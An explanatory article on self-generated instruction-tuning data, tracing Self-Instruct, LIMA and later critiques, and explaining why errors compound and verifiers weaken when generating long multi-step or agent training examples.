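# Self-generated instruction data and its limits on long, hard tasks

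## What is self-instruction, and why does it work for everyday tasks?

Self-instruction trains a language model on tasks and answers that a language model wrote. People supply a small set of examples, the model generates thousands more like them, and software removes the obvious failures. Training on the rest makes the model much better at doing what a user asks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method when the usual alternative was to pay people to write the examples. The method suits short, common requests, but *LongAlign*, a January 2024 paper on training models to handle long inputs, reported trouble extending it to very long conversations, long-term role-play and agent tasks with long histories.

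A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, its first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict text from the web, books and code. The resulting model, called a pretrained or base model, is good at continuing documents, but that doesn't always make it helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

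Instruction tuning is further training that deals with this problem. The training data are pairs of instructions and good responses. For an instruction $I$, an optional input $X$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model to lower

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid I, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which means making each token of the response more probable given the request and the response up to that point. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is correct. The quality of the result therefore rests on whoever, or whatever, wrote the responses.

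The model that writes the training data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. In the original version of self-instruction, one model filled both roles. In distillation, the student trains on the output of a different and usually stronger model. The difference matters because training on a stronger model's output can teach the student answers it would almost never have produced itself, while the student's own output contains only what it can already write. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that tuning raises the likelihood of whatever behavior the examples contain but does not help the model discover behavior they lack.

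Researchers use the terms "self-instruction" and "self-improvement" loosely. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model often cited as a success of self-instruction, borrowed the procedure for inventing tasks but took its answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so it was a case of distillation. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a purer case, Dromedary. Its base model wrote both the tasks and the answers, guided by fewer than 300 lines of human text, including sixteen principles and five worked examples. A more recent survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), defines self-improvement to include the use of teacher models and outside judges, provided that the loop runs without people.

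A verifier judges generated answers. It can be a program that runs code against tests, a person with a marking sheet, or another model. The yield is the share of generated examples that are correct before any filtering. A low yield is tolerable if a good verifier can pick out the correct examples. The 2022 pipeline's success is surprising because it had no real verifier.

### The 2022 pipeline, step by step

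The generator was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model from OpenAI. Wang and his labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked instance (an output, plus an input if the task needs one). Twenty-five were classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of labels.

To generate new tasks, the pipeline draws eight instructions at random from the pool: six written by people and, for variety, two that the model generated in earlier rounds. The prompt presents them as a numbered list under a line asking for a series of tasks, and it breaks off at "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it stops by itself, runs out of space or reaches a sixteenth task. The prompt is formatted this way because an untuned model cannot reliably follow a request for new tasks but is good at extending a document that looks like a list of them.

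Next, the model sorts each new instruction into classification or non-classification, guided by 31 labeled seed instructions in the prompt. For non-classification tasks, the model writes the input first and then the output. Wang and colleagues found that using this order for classification tasks produced too many examples with the same label. When asked for examples of detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. For classification tasks, they instead had the model list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one.

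A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form of the score is $2L/(m+n)$, which runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. For example, "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a funny poem about the moon" have seven words each and share five in order (write, a, poem, about, the). Their score is 10/14, or 0.71, so if the first is already in the pool, the filter drops the second. Because the filter compares only wording, it would pass "Compose verses describing the ocean", which asks for nearly the same thing as the first instruction but shares only the word "the" with it and scores 0.17.

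Other rules are cruder. The pipeline discards instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and instructions that are too long or too short. It also drops exact duplicates, outputs that repeat the input, and instances that give different outputs for the same input. Only the last rule relates to correctness, and it misses any wrong output that no other output contradicts.

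The final step is ordinary instruction tuning of GPT-3 on the remaining data. The researchers trained for two passes over the data and varied the layout, sometimes putting a label before the task, so that the model would not depend on one format. Generating the dataset cost about $600, and tuning cost $338.

### What GPT-3 wrote

The procedure produced 52,445 instructions, about 11,600 of them for classification tasks, and 82,439 instances. Instructions averaged 16 words, non-empty inputs 13, and outputs 19. The generator was limited to 300 tokens when writing instances, so it could not produce long answers.

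The tasks were fairly varied. The twenty most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects (as in "write a story"), covered only 14% of the set. To check quality, one of the researchers reviewed 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each, and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited their instruction, and 58% of the outputs were acceptable. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases. With a sample of 200, the figure for outputs could be off by about seven points either way. The reviewed data had already passed the filters, so the result is not strictly the yield before filtering, but the filters hardly check correctness and so cannot have changed it much.

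The failures were of several kinds. One task called for a story built from a list of words but didn't include the list. The answer to "What is your salary?" was a fragment of Python code. In another example, the task was to identify the highest-earning candidate from six rows of numbers, and the answer was "Highest salary". The reviewer's standard was not strict either. One example marked valid is an explanation of how to tie shoelaces that has the tone and layout of a good answer but would leave the shoe untied, because it involves wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

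### What the training achieved

The main test was a set of 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. The models had not seen these tasks and got no worked examples. Scores measure ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
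| T5-LM (11 billion parameters) | none | 25.7 |
| GPT-3 | human-written prompts from the T0 project | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | its own generated data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | human demonstrations and private user data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | SuperNI training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | its own data and SuperNI training tasks | 51.6 |

Self-instruction became famous because training GPT-3 on its own output brought it within a point of InstructGPT-001. Of OpenAI's models, InstructGPT-001 had the most similar training, except that people wrote its demonstrations.

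GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 is a poor measure of its ability. T5-LM, which has a sixteenth of the parameters and no instruction tuning, scored almost four times as much, but it was not a more capable model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Surplus words greatly reduce an overlap score, even when the answer also contains the right words. Much of the 33-point gain probably came from staying on topic and stopping at the right point.

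To test the models in conditions closer to real use, the researchers wrote 252 new tasks of the kind people might bring to an assistant, such as writing emails, social media posts and small programs. They rated the models' answers on four levels, without seeing which model had written which. If the top two levels are counted as acceptable, the self-trained GPT-3 came 5% behind InstructGPT-001. Later InstructGPT versions did clearly better than both.

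On these user tasks, the improvement from more data nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. On SuperNI, it levelled off after a few hundred. Better answers still helped. When InstructGPT-003, the strongest general model available to the team, rewrote all the outputs and GPT-3 trained on the corrected set, the result improved by 10%. This experiment was distillation, and it suggests how much the wrong answers had hurt performance. The effect was much smaller than one might expect from a dataset in which about two in five answers were unacceptable.

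### Why such noisy data was enough

Wang and colleagues' explanation was that the faulty examples were still useful as guidance because most had the right format or were partly right. Tuning strengthens whatever the examples have in common. The mistakes in the GPT-3 data were mostly different from each other, with one example wrong about a salary and another about a shoelace, so tuning had no consistent error to strengthen. In nearly all the examples, a request came first, the text after it addressed the request, and the text then ended. GPT-3 had already learned from pretraining how to write an email or name the countries in a paragraph, but it lacked the habit of doing so on request. Tuning can also strengthen errors that repeat, and the run of grammar examples that all had the same label was serious enough to need its own fix.

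If this account is right, a very small number of good examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples: 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, 200 they wrote themselves, and 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and judged them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples.

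Smaller experiments in the same paper separately tested the quality, variety and number of training examples. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality raised the score by half a point, and varied questions led to higher scores than uniform ones. Increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold made no visible difference, which agrees with the early plateaus in the GPT-3 experiments.

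Differences in length complicate the comparison with Alpaca. The LIMA examples average about 750 tokens. Alpaca's average about 190, based on the dataset sizes Lambert gives in his lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Crowd workers may have preferred LIMA's answers because they were fuller. Length seems to have mattered for Dromedary too. Sun and colleagues found that the self-trained model answered too briefly, so they added a separate training stage to make its answers longer.

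Zhou and colleagues also tested their model in conversation, though they had trained it only on single-turn examples. In six of ten live chats, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. After they added 30 dialogues to the training set, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They took this as further proof that the model already had the skill before they added the dialogues. That seems fair for chats of four or five turns, but the result gives little evidence about chats of a hundred turns.

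### Does tuning add skill, or only form?

Critics have challenged the hypothesis since 2023, and the strongest objection concerns how its proponents measured success. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the math copy in well under 1% of cases. A judge can evidently prefer a wrong answer that is well presented, so preference scores like those for LIMA are weak evidence of ability.

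They also sorted the mistakes by type and found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the examples increased into the thousands. Accuracy rose along a power law, which means that each further gain required multiplying the amount of data. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

Whether that amounts to new skill depends on what one means by a skill being "already there". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the phrase exact. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if the program may use the pretrained model for free:

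$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T, \text{ using model } \theta, \text{ is at least } \delta \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $P$ is the program. The program has to contain everything the adaptation adds, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of altered parameters. If a very short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already have been in the model.

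The programs can be very short. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (roughly 545 bytes, or a few sentences of text) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. At such lengths the best programs were mostly prompts with a few examples, which cannot teach a model arithmetic. The final gains took much longer programs. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, it took a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach the best score its base version could attain. After the developers' full post-training (instruction tuning and the stages that follow it), models came close to their best scores with almost no program. The comparison slightly favors post-training, since its data included training problems for the same tests. The method can show only that a short program exists, not that a long one is necessary.

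This does much to settle the dispute. Pretraining makes good performance possible, a small amount of fine-tuning data achieves most of it, and much more data is needed to achieve the rest. LIMA measured the early gains, and Raghavendra measured the later ones.

The benefit of tuning can depend on model size. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave 16 base and tuned models twenty attempts at each problem and counted it solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B reached 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. On the harder MATH-500, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. The large base models had little left to gain from tuning. But the researchers sampled only the base models with a method that forces the attempts to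 start in different ways, which probably helped them. The score also counts a right answer anywhere in twenty attempts, while a user normally sees one. Tuning can make a single attempt much more likely to be right without raising the twenty-attempt score.

Studies of the models' internals tend to support the same conclusion. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) examined seven pairs of base and tuned models and found the internal feature associated with analogies in every base model, although the models differed in how readily they used it before tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) traced much of the change in responses to words that organize an answer, such as an opening "To find" that leads the model to work step by step. That example also shows why form and skill are hard to separate, because a model that starts in the right way is more likely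 to reach the right answer.

When a model lacks a skill, tuning may teach it only the format of an answer. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, reports an experiment with two small models of 600 million parameters, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Before tuning, neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Tuning on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions taught them to answer in the proper format. They then scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give.

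Wang and his co-authors wrote that they would not be surprised if most of their method's gains came on tasks that are frequent in the pretraining data, and that the method might be brittle on uncommon or creative instructions. They did not test this. Their published sample answers are consistent with the worry but too few to prove it. The self-trained GPT-3 did well with tips for nervous speakers and the pros and cons of remote work, but it mistranslated a sentence of formal logic, and when asked to rewrite "David wears a hat everyday" with alliteration, it returned the sentence almost unchanged.

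Self-instruction depends almost entirely on skill the model already has, because a model that writes its own examples brings in no outside knowledge beyond the few seed examples. Raghavendra's math examples, by contrast, came from people who could do the math. In 2022, GPT-3 already had plenty of skill at writing emails and lists.

### Self-instruction in 2026

The general idea behind the 2022 experiments has become standard, although their models are long obsolete and few developers would now train on unchecked answers. Lambert writes that synthetic data, meaning data that comes wholly or partly from a model, has "largely won" for instruction tuning because at scale it is better than what most human writers produce. He dates the change to models of GPT-4's class and considers earlier ones too unreliable. The GPT-3 result does not really contradict him, because teaching a base model to respond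 at all is easier than improving a model that already responds well.

The most visible change is that real tasks have partly replaced invented ones. Developers now have large collections of requests that people sent to chatbots. Two recent papers draw on such collections, and both use distillation. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) takes 250,333 user instructions from one collection and has an already tuned model answer them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, describes adding prompts from another collection and replacing old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

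Checking has also become much more thorough. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline for NVIDIA's open model in which chat data starts from real user prompts. GLM-5, another developer's model, writes several candidate replies to each prompt, and a separate model trained to score responses picks the best. For GPU programs, the pipeline compiles each candidate, tests its numerical results, times it, and keeps the fastest correct version. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) notes that recent pipelines for reasoning data often rely on stronger teacher models, known correct answers, or outside verifiers, none of which the 2022 method used.

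Where models still invent the tasks, the main difficulty is that the tasks are too similar. *It's All Training* reports that prompting a single large model for questions, even with rotating instructions, produces a narrow range of phrasings and formats. It instead bases each question on a passage from one of about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and picks the question type, difficulty, style and kind of user at random. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always give one. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has the generator reason before it writes a task, then filters the results, and uses the original method as its baseline. Some developers use generated tasks mainly to fill gaps in a model's abilities. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 3.16 million examples for a small on-device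 model, of which 116,600 were synthetic examples made for this purpose.

The examples have also grown longer. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example therefore grew from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000. A model has to get nearly all of that added text right from beginning to end.

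## Why are long tasks harder to generate than short ones?

A long task gives the generator more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. As correct examples become rare, they become harder to pick out. The problem came up in early 2024, when *LongAlign* (Bai, Lv et al., 2024) extended self-instruction to long inputs.

The team collected 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens from nine sources, including books, academic papers, encyclopedias and code. For each text, Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, wrote five questions and answered one that the team picked at random. To vary the questions, the team switched between four prompts, which asked for general questions, summaries, facts, or reasoning across several parts of the text.

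The student was ChatGLM3-6B, a six-billion-parameter model whose input limit the team had raised to 64,000 tokens. They tested it on LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 questions about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with one written by a person. The student scored 3.73 when trained only on ordinary short chats. Adding 5,000 of the long examples raised the score to 5.97, and adding all 10,000 raised it to 6.21, with no loss on short tasks. An older set of 12,000 examples, whose long texts were all papers and books, raised it only to 4.46, so variety mattered as well as length.

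In a section on limitations, Bai and colleagues gave two reasons why their data did not cover conversations of hundreds or thousands of turns, long-term role-play or long agent histories. Models were poor at these tasks, so people seldom used them that way and left few real examples to collect. The models' poor performance also made it hard to generate examples with them. This was an observation, and the paper reports no experiment to support it, such as a trial pipeline for long conversations or a count of how many came out badly.

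The observation is plausible because, in the successful case, people had already written the long documents. Claude had to read up to 64,000 tokens, but it wrote only a question and an answer, and a mistake in the answer didn't affect the document. A new 500-turn conversation has no existing document to draw on, so the generator has to write the whole conversation itself, and each turn has to fit the turns before it.

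### How small errors add up

The simplest model of the problem assumes that a task has $H$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. $H$ is the horizon, the number of dependent steps or turns in the task. The chance of getting everything right is then

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^H.$$

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
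|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A generator that gets each step right 99% of the time would seem excellent on short tasks, but it would succeed on a 500-step task only about once in 152 attempts.

The rule that one failure ruins everything fits a calculation better than a chat, where a clumsy reply at turn 40 may do little harm. Errors matter more in long training examples than in the faulty examples that GPT-3 generated and learned a great deal from. Those mainly had to teach it to respond to a request, whereas a long example has to teach the student to keep track of things over hundreds of steps. If the generator loses track at step 40 of 500, the remaining 460 steps teach the wrong habit.

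The same arithmetic also means that small improvements in the generator can matter a lot. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% chance of success, $H_s$ is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change scores on a test of short tasks, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. A statement about what models could not generate in January 2024 may therefore go out of date quickly.

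### Why filtering may not help

A developer who needs one good trajectory (the full record of a many-step task) could generate 152 and keep the one that worked. If a program can check the result exactly, as it can for some agent tasks, the only drawback is the extra computing time. Other verifiers make mistakes, which matter more when few attempts succeed.

Suppose that a share $y$ of the generated examples are correct, and that the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the correct ones and a share $f$ of the incorrect ones. Among the examples it accepts, the correct share is

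$$\frac{yt}{yt + (1-y)f}.$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct examples and 10% of incorrect ones. If the yield, the share of generated examples that are correct, is 90%, which is realistic for easy short tasks, then 99% of the accepted examples are correct. That figure falls to 50% at a yield of 10%, and to 8% at a yield of 1%. At the 1% yield, 10 of every 1,000 trajectories are correct, and the verifier accepts 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 incorrect ones. For 90% of the accepted examples to be correct at that yield, the verifier could accept only about one in a thousand incorrect examples.

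Combining verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent verifiers of this quality must all approve an example, the share of approved examples that are correct rises from 8% to 88% at a 1% yield. But three copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that verifiers often rely on the same information as the model they are checking, so a false belief can mislead both.

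Verifiers also tend to get worse as the material gets longer. The LongAlign researchers did not show GPT-4 the long documents when it scored answers, because they thought no model at the time could judge answers with so much text in its input. More recent models still struggle. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a test in which models had to diagnose errors in 148 agent trajectories, and the best model scored 11%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the individual steps of agents, looked separately at the longest quarter of its trajectories. On these, Google's Gemini did much worse when it judged without reasoning first, but stayed fairly stable when it reasoned. Models commonly missed small factual errors or broken rules in long messages. As tasks get longer, $y$ falls and $f$ may rise, and both changes make the accepted set worse.

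### Does one mistake lead to more?

The formula $p^H$ assumes that steps are independent and that mistakes can't be repaired. Neither assumption is quite true of real models, and one makes the formula's estimate too high while the other makes it too low.

Recovery from errors makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. Wang, Wen and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step in their example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never fixed, the chance that a run is still clean after 100 steps is about 5%. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that figure rises to about 60%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a generator can be useful without being nearly perfect at every step, as long as it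 detects its mistakes.

The same paper contains evidence that agents often don't. It examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the first error entered. The median first error came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover overall.

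Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors also make later errors more likely. Their task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure would be a failure to carry out simple steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

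All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the seven tested this way, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, was less than 50% likely to have gotten every total right. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would still have been 86%. The models had trouble looking up numbers and adding them while keeping a total up to date, although they were almost perfect at both lookup and addition when the researchers tested each separately.

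Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over mistakes alone could not explain the fall. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

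Both causes were real. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. This effect was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Model size did not help here, and larger models were, if anything, more sensitive. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, where a model learns to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, so it tends to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

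Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. When the researchers turned on the models' "thinking" mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of earlier answers. The models also worked out each turn without using those answers.

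Other remedies were less successful. Asking a model to check its earlier total at each turn helped some models at first, but the checks used up the available context and contained mistakes. Taking a majority vote over several answers barely helped. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but only because this task requires nothing from the past except the last total, whereas the early scenes of a long role-play are harder to drop.

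Reasoning also let models do many more steps within one answer. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six additions at once without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These were 2025 models on an artificial task, so the figures indicate the effect of reasoning but not how long a useful agent can work.

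The evidence for self-conditioning is weaker in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a GPT-4 coding agent that eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap must come from difficulty, because hard problems cause both the first failure and the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. This pattern fits neither a constant error rate nor a steady decline, and the loops did not seem to depend on how full the model's context was.

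An error can last even when it doesn't cause new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning, including a counter that went up by one at each step. Across 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one past counter value in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. This suggests that it is better to correct a trajectory while the generator is writing it than to judge it at the end, but the correct value has to come from outside the generator.

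Other experiments show that long exact work is possible. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5 hashes, which are 128-bit codes calculated from a text. The computation took 196 dependent tool calls, and the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Of 34 runs on one provider's service that produced a final code, 21 were exactly right. Another 71 runs there produced no code, although some of those were development runs that the researchers had stopped. The model therefore succeeded in 62% of finished runs but 20% of all runs, which corresponds to a success rate between 99.2% and 99.8% per call under the simple formula.

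Keeping the model's reasoning in its context between calls made the largest difference, and without it success collapsed. Models did well without their old reasoning in the running-total experiment because the visible answer contained everything the next turn needed, but the MD5 task also required the model to keep its place in a long procedure. Even a 20% yield would be fine for training data here, because a few lines of code can check the answer exactly.

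### Training on short chains before long ones

One way around the problem is to train a model on short chains of steps until it succeeds at them, then move to slightly longer ones, so that nobody has to generate a correct long example at the start. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tried this in *h1* with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which they joined so that each answer became part of the next question. In one example, the first problem is to find how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at \$12 an hour. The answer is \$10, and the wallet in the second problem costs ten times that amount. The second answer sets the number of pages in a letter in the third problem. Because the parts come from existing problems with known answers, the final answer can be checked however long the chain is.

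The chains also provide another test of whether steps are independent. Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, the model in the main experiment, solved 82.8% of single problems. Independent errors would give 68.5% for chains of two and 56.8% for chains of three. The actual figures were 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by adding a second factor to the formula. In their version, the chance of being right through step $j$ is

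$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is the chance of solving a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of skills that matter only in a chain, such as remembering an earlier answer and using it in the right place. If $\sigma_j$ is low, practice on single problems won't help much.

They trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each chain several times, and training made the attempts with the right final answer more likely. The model received no credit for correct intermediate steps. It trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The comparison models in the table used the same amount of compute.

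| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Short chains first | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on short chains first was the only method that clearly helped on chains of four and five problems. Each stage also prepared the model for the next one. After training on chains of up to three, its accuracy on chains of four had already risen from 6.7% to 15.6%. The gains carried over to harder math problems that were not built from chains. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. The final accuracy on chains of five is still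 poor compared with the 47% expected of a model that solves 86% of single problems and makes independent errors.

The paper's proof shows why the order matters. Let $q_j$ be the chance that step $j$ is right when all earlier steps were. A whole chain of $h$ steps is right with probability $s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$, and the model earns a reward only in that case. With $N$ attempts, the ratio of useful signal to random noise in a training update is proportional to $N s_h$. If the model starts on the full horizon $H$, $s_H$ shrinks exponentially as $H$ grows, so the number of attempts must grow exponentially. With an 80% chance at each of 100 steps, for example, only about one attempt in five billion would earn a reward.

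Now suppose the model trains on the first step until it succeeds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, then on the second, and so on. An overall success rate of $c$ requires $(1-\varepsilon)^H \geq c$, so $\varepsilon$ must be roughly $-\ln c / H$. For a 50% success rate over 100 steps, each step has to succeed about 99.3% of the time. At every stage, the earlier steps all succeed in at least half of the attempts, so plenty of attempts reach the step being trained. Toward the end of a stage, most attempts succeed, and the batch has to be large enough to include some of the rare failures. That takes about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts, which grows in proportion to $H$. The total over all stages therefore grows polynomially in $H$ rather than exponentially.

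This result depends on several simplifications. The proof gives each step's chain-specific skill its own parameters and assumes the model doesn't forget earlier steps as it learns later ones. It also assumes the model starts with a reasonable chance of getting each step right once the earlier ones are right. A model that never gets step 30 right would get stuck there, however well it handled the first 29.

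A more practical limit is that every stage needs a way to recognize success. Math chains have a correct answer at every length, but role-play has no answer key, even at ten turns. Where good checks exist, the method needs few long examples. Motwani and colleagues found that a training set weighted toward short chains could work about as well as one with equal numbers of each length, if they trained for longer.

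### Writing a long text in planned parts

Another approach is to divide a long output into pieces that the generator can already write well. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed this method after finding that models could read more than 100,000 tokens but wrote no more than about 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000.

LongWriter traces the limit on answer length to instruction tuning. Three versions of GLM-4-9B, trained on data with answers of at most 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, wrote answers of up to about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Ordinary self-instruction can't raise this limit, because a model that stops at 2,000 words writes training examples that stop there too. Errors in the examples matter little here, because the generator never produces a long one.

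Their solution, AgentWrite, has the model first plan the text, giving each paragraph a main point and a target length of 200 to 1,000 words. The model then writes the paragraphs one at a time, with the request, the plan and everything written so far in its input. This let OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 20,000 words. On requests for 4,000 words or more, its score for meeting the requested length rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100. Its quality score also rose slightly, from 85.3 to 87.5, although GPT-4o itself was the judge. The texts sometimes repeated earlier points. When the model wrote each paragraph without seeing the others, quality on the longest texts fell to 80.9, mostly because the paragraphs fitted together less well.

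The team then used AgentWrite and GPT-4o to answer 6,000 requests for long texts and added the results to the training data of GLM-4-9B. On the longest requests, the model's length score rose from 0 to 80.3 and its quality score from 71.9 to 77.3. Its longest outputs were between 10,000 and 20,000 words, written in one go without a separate planning stage. The remaining limit again seemed to come from the data, which contained fewer than 100 examples of 20,000 words or more.

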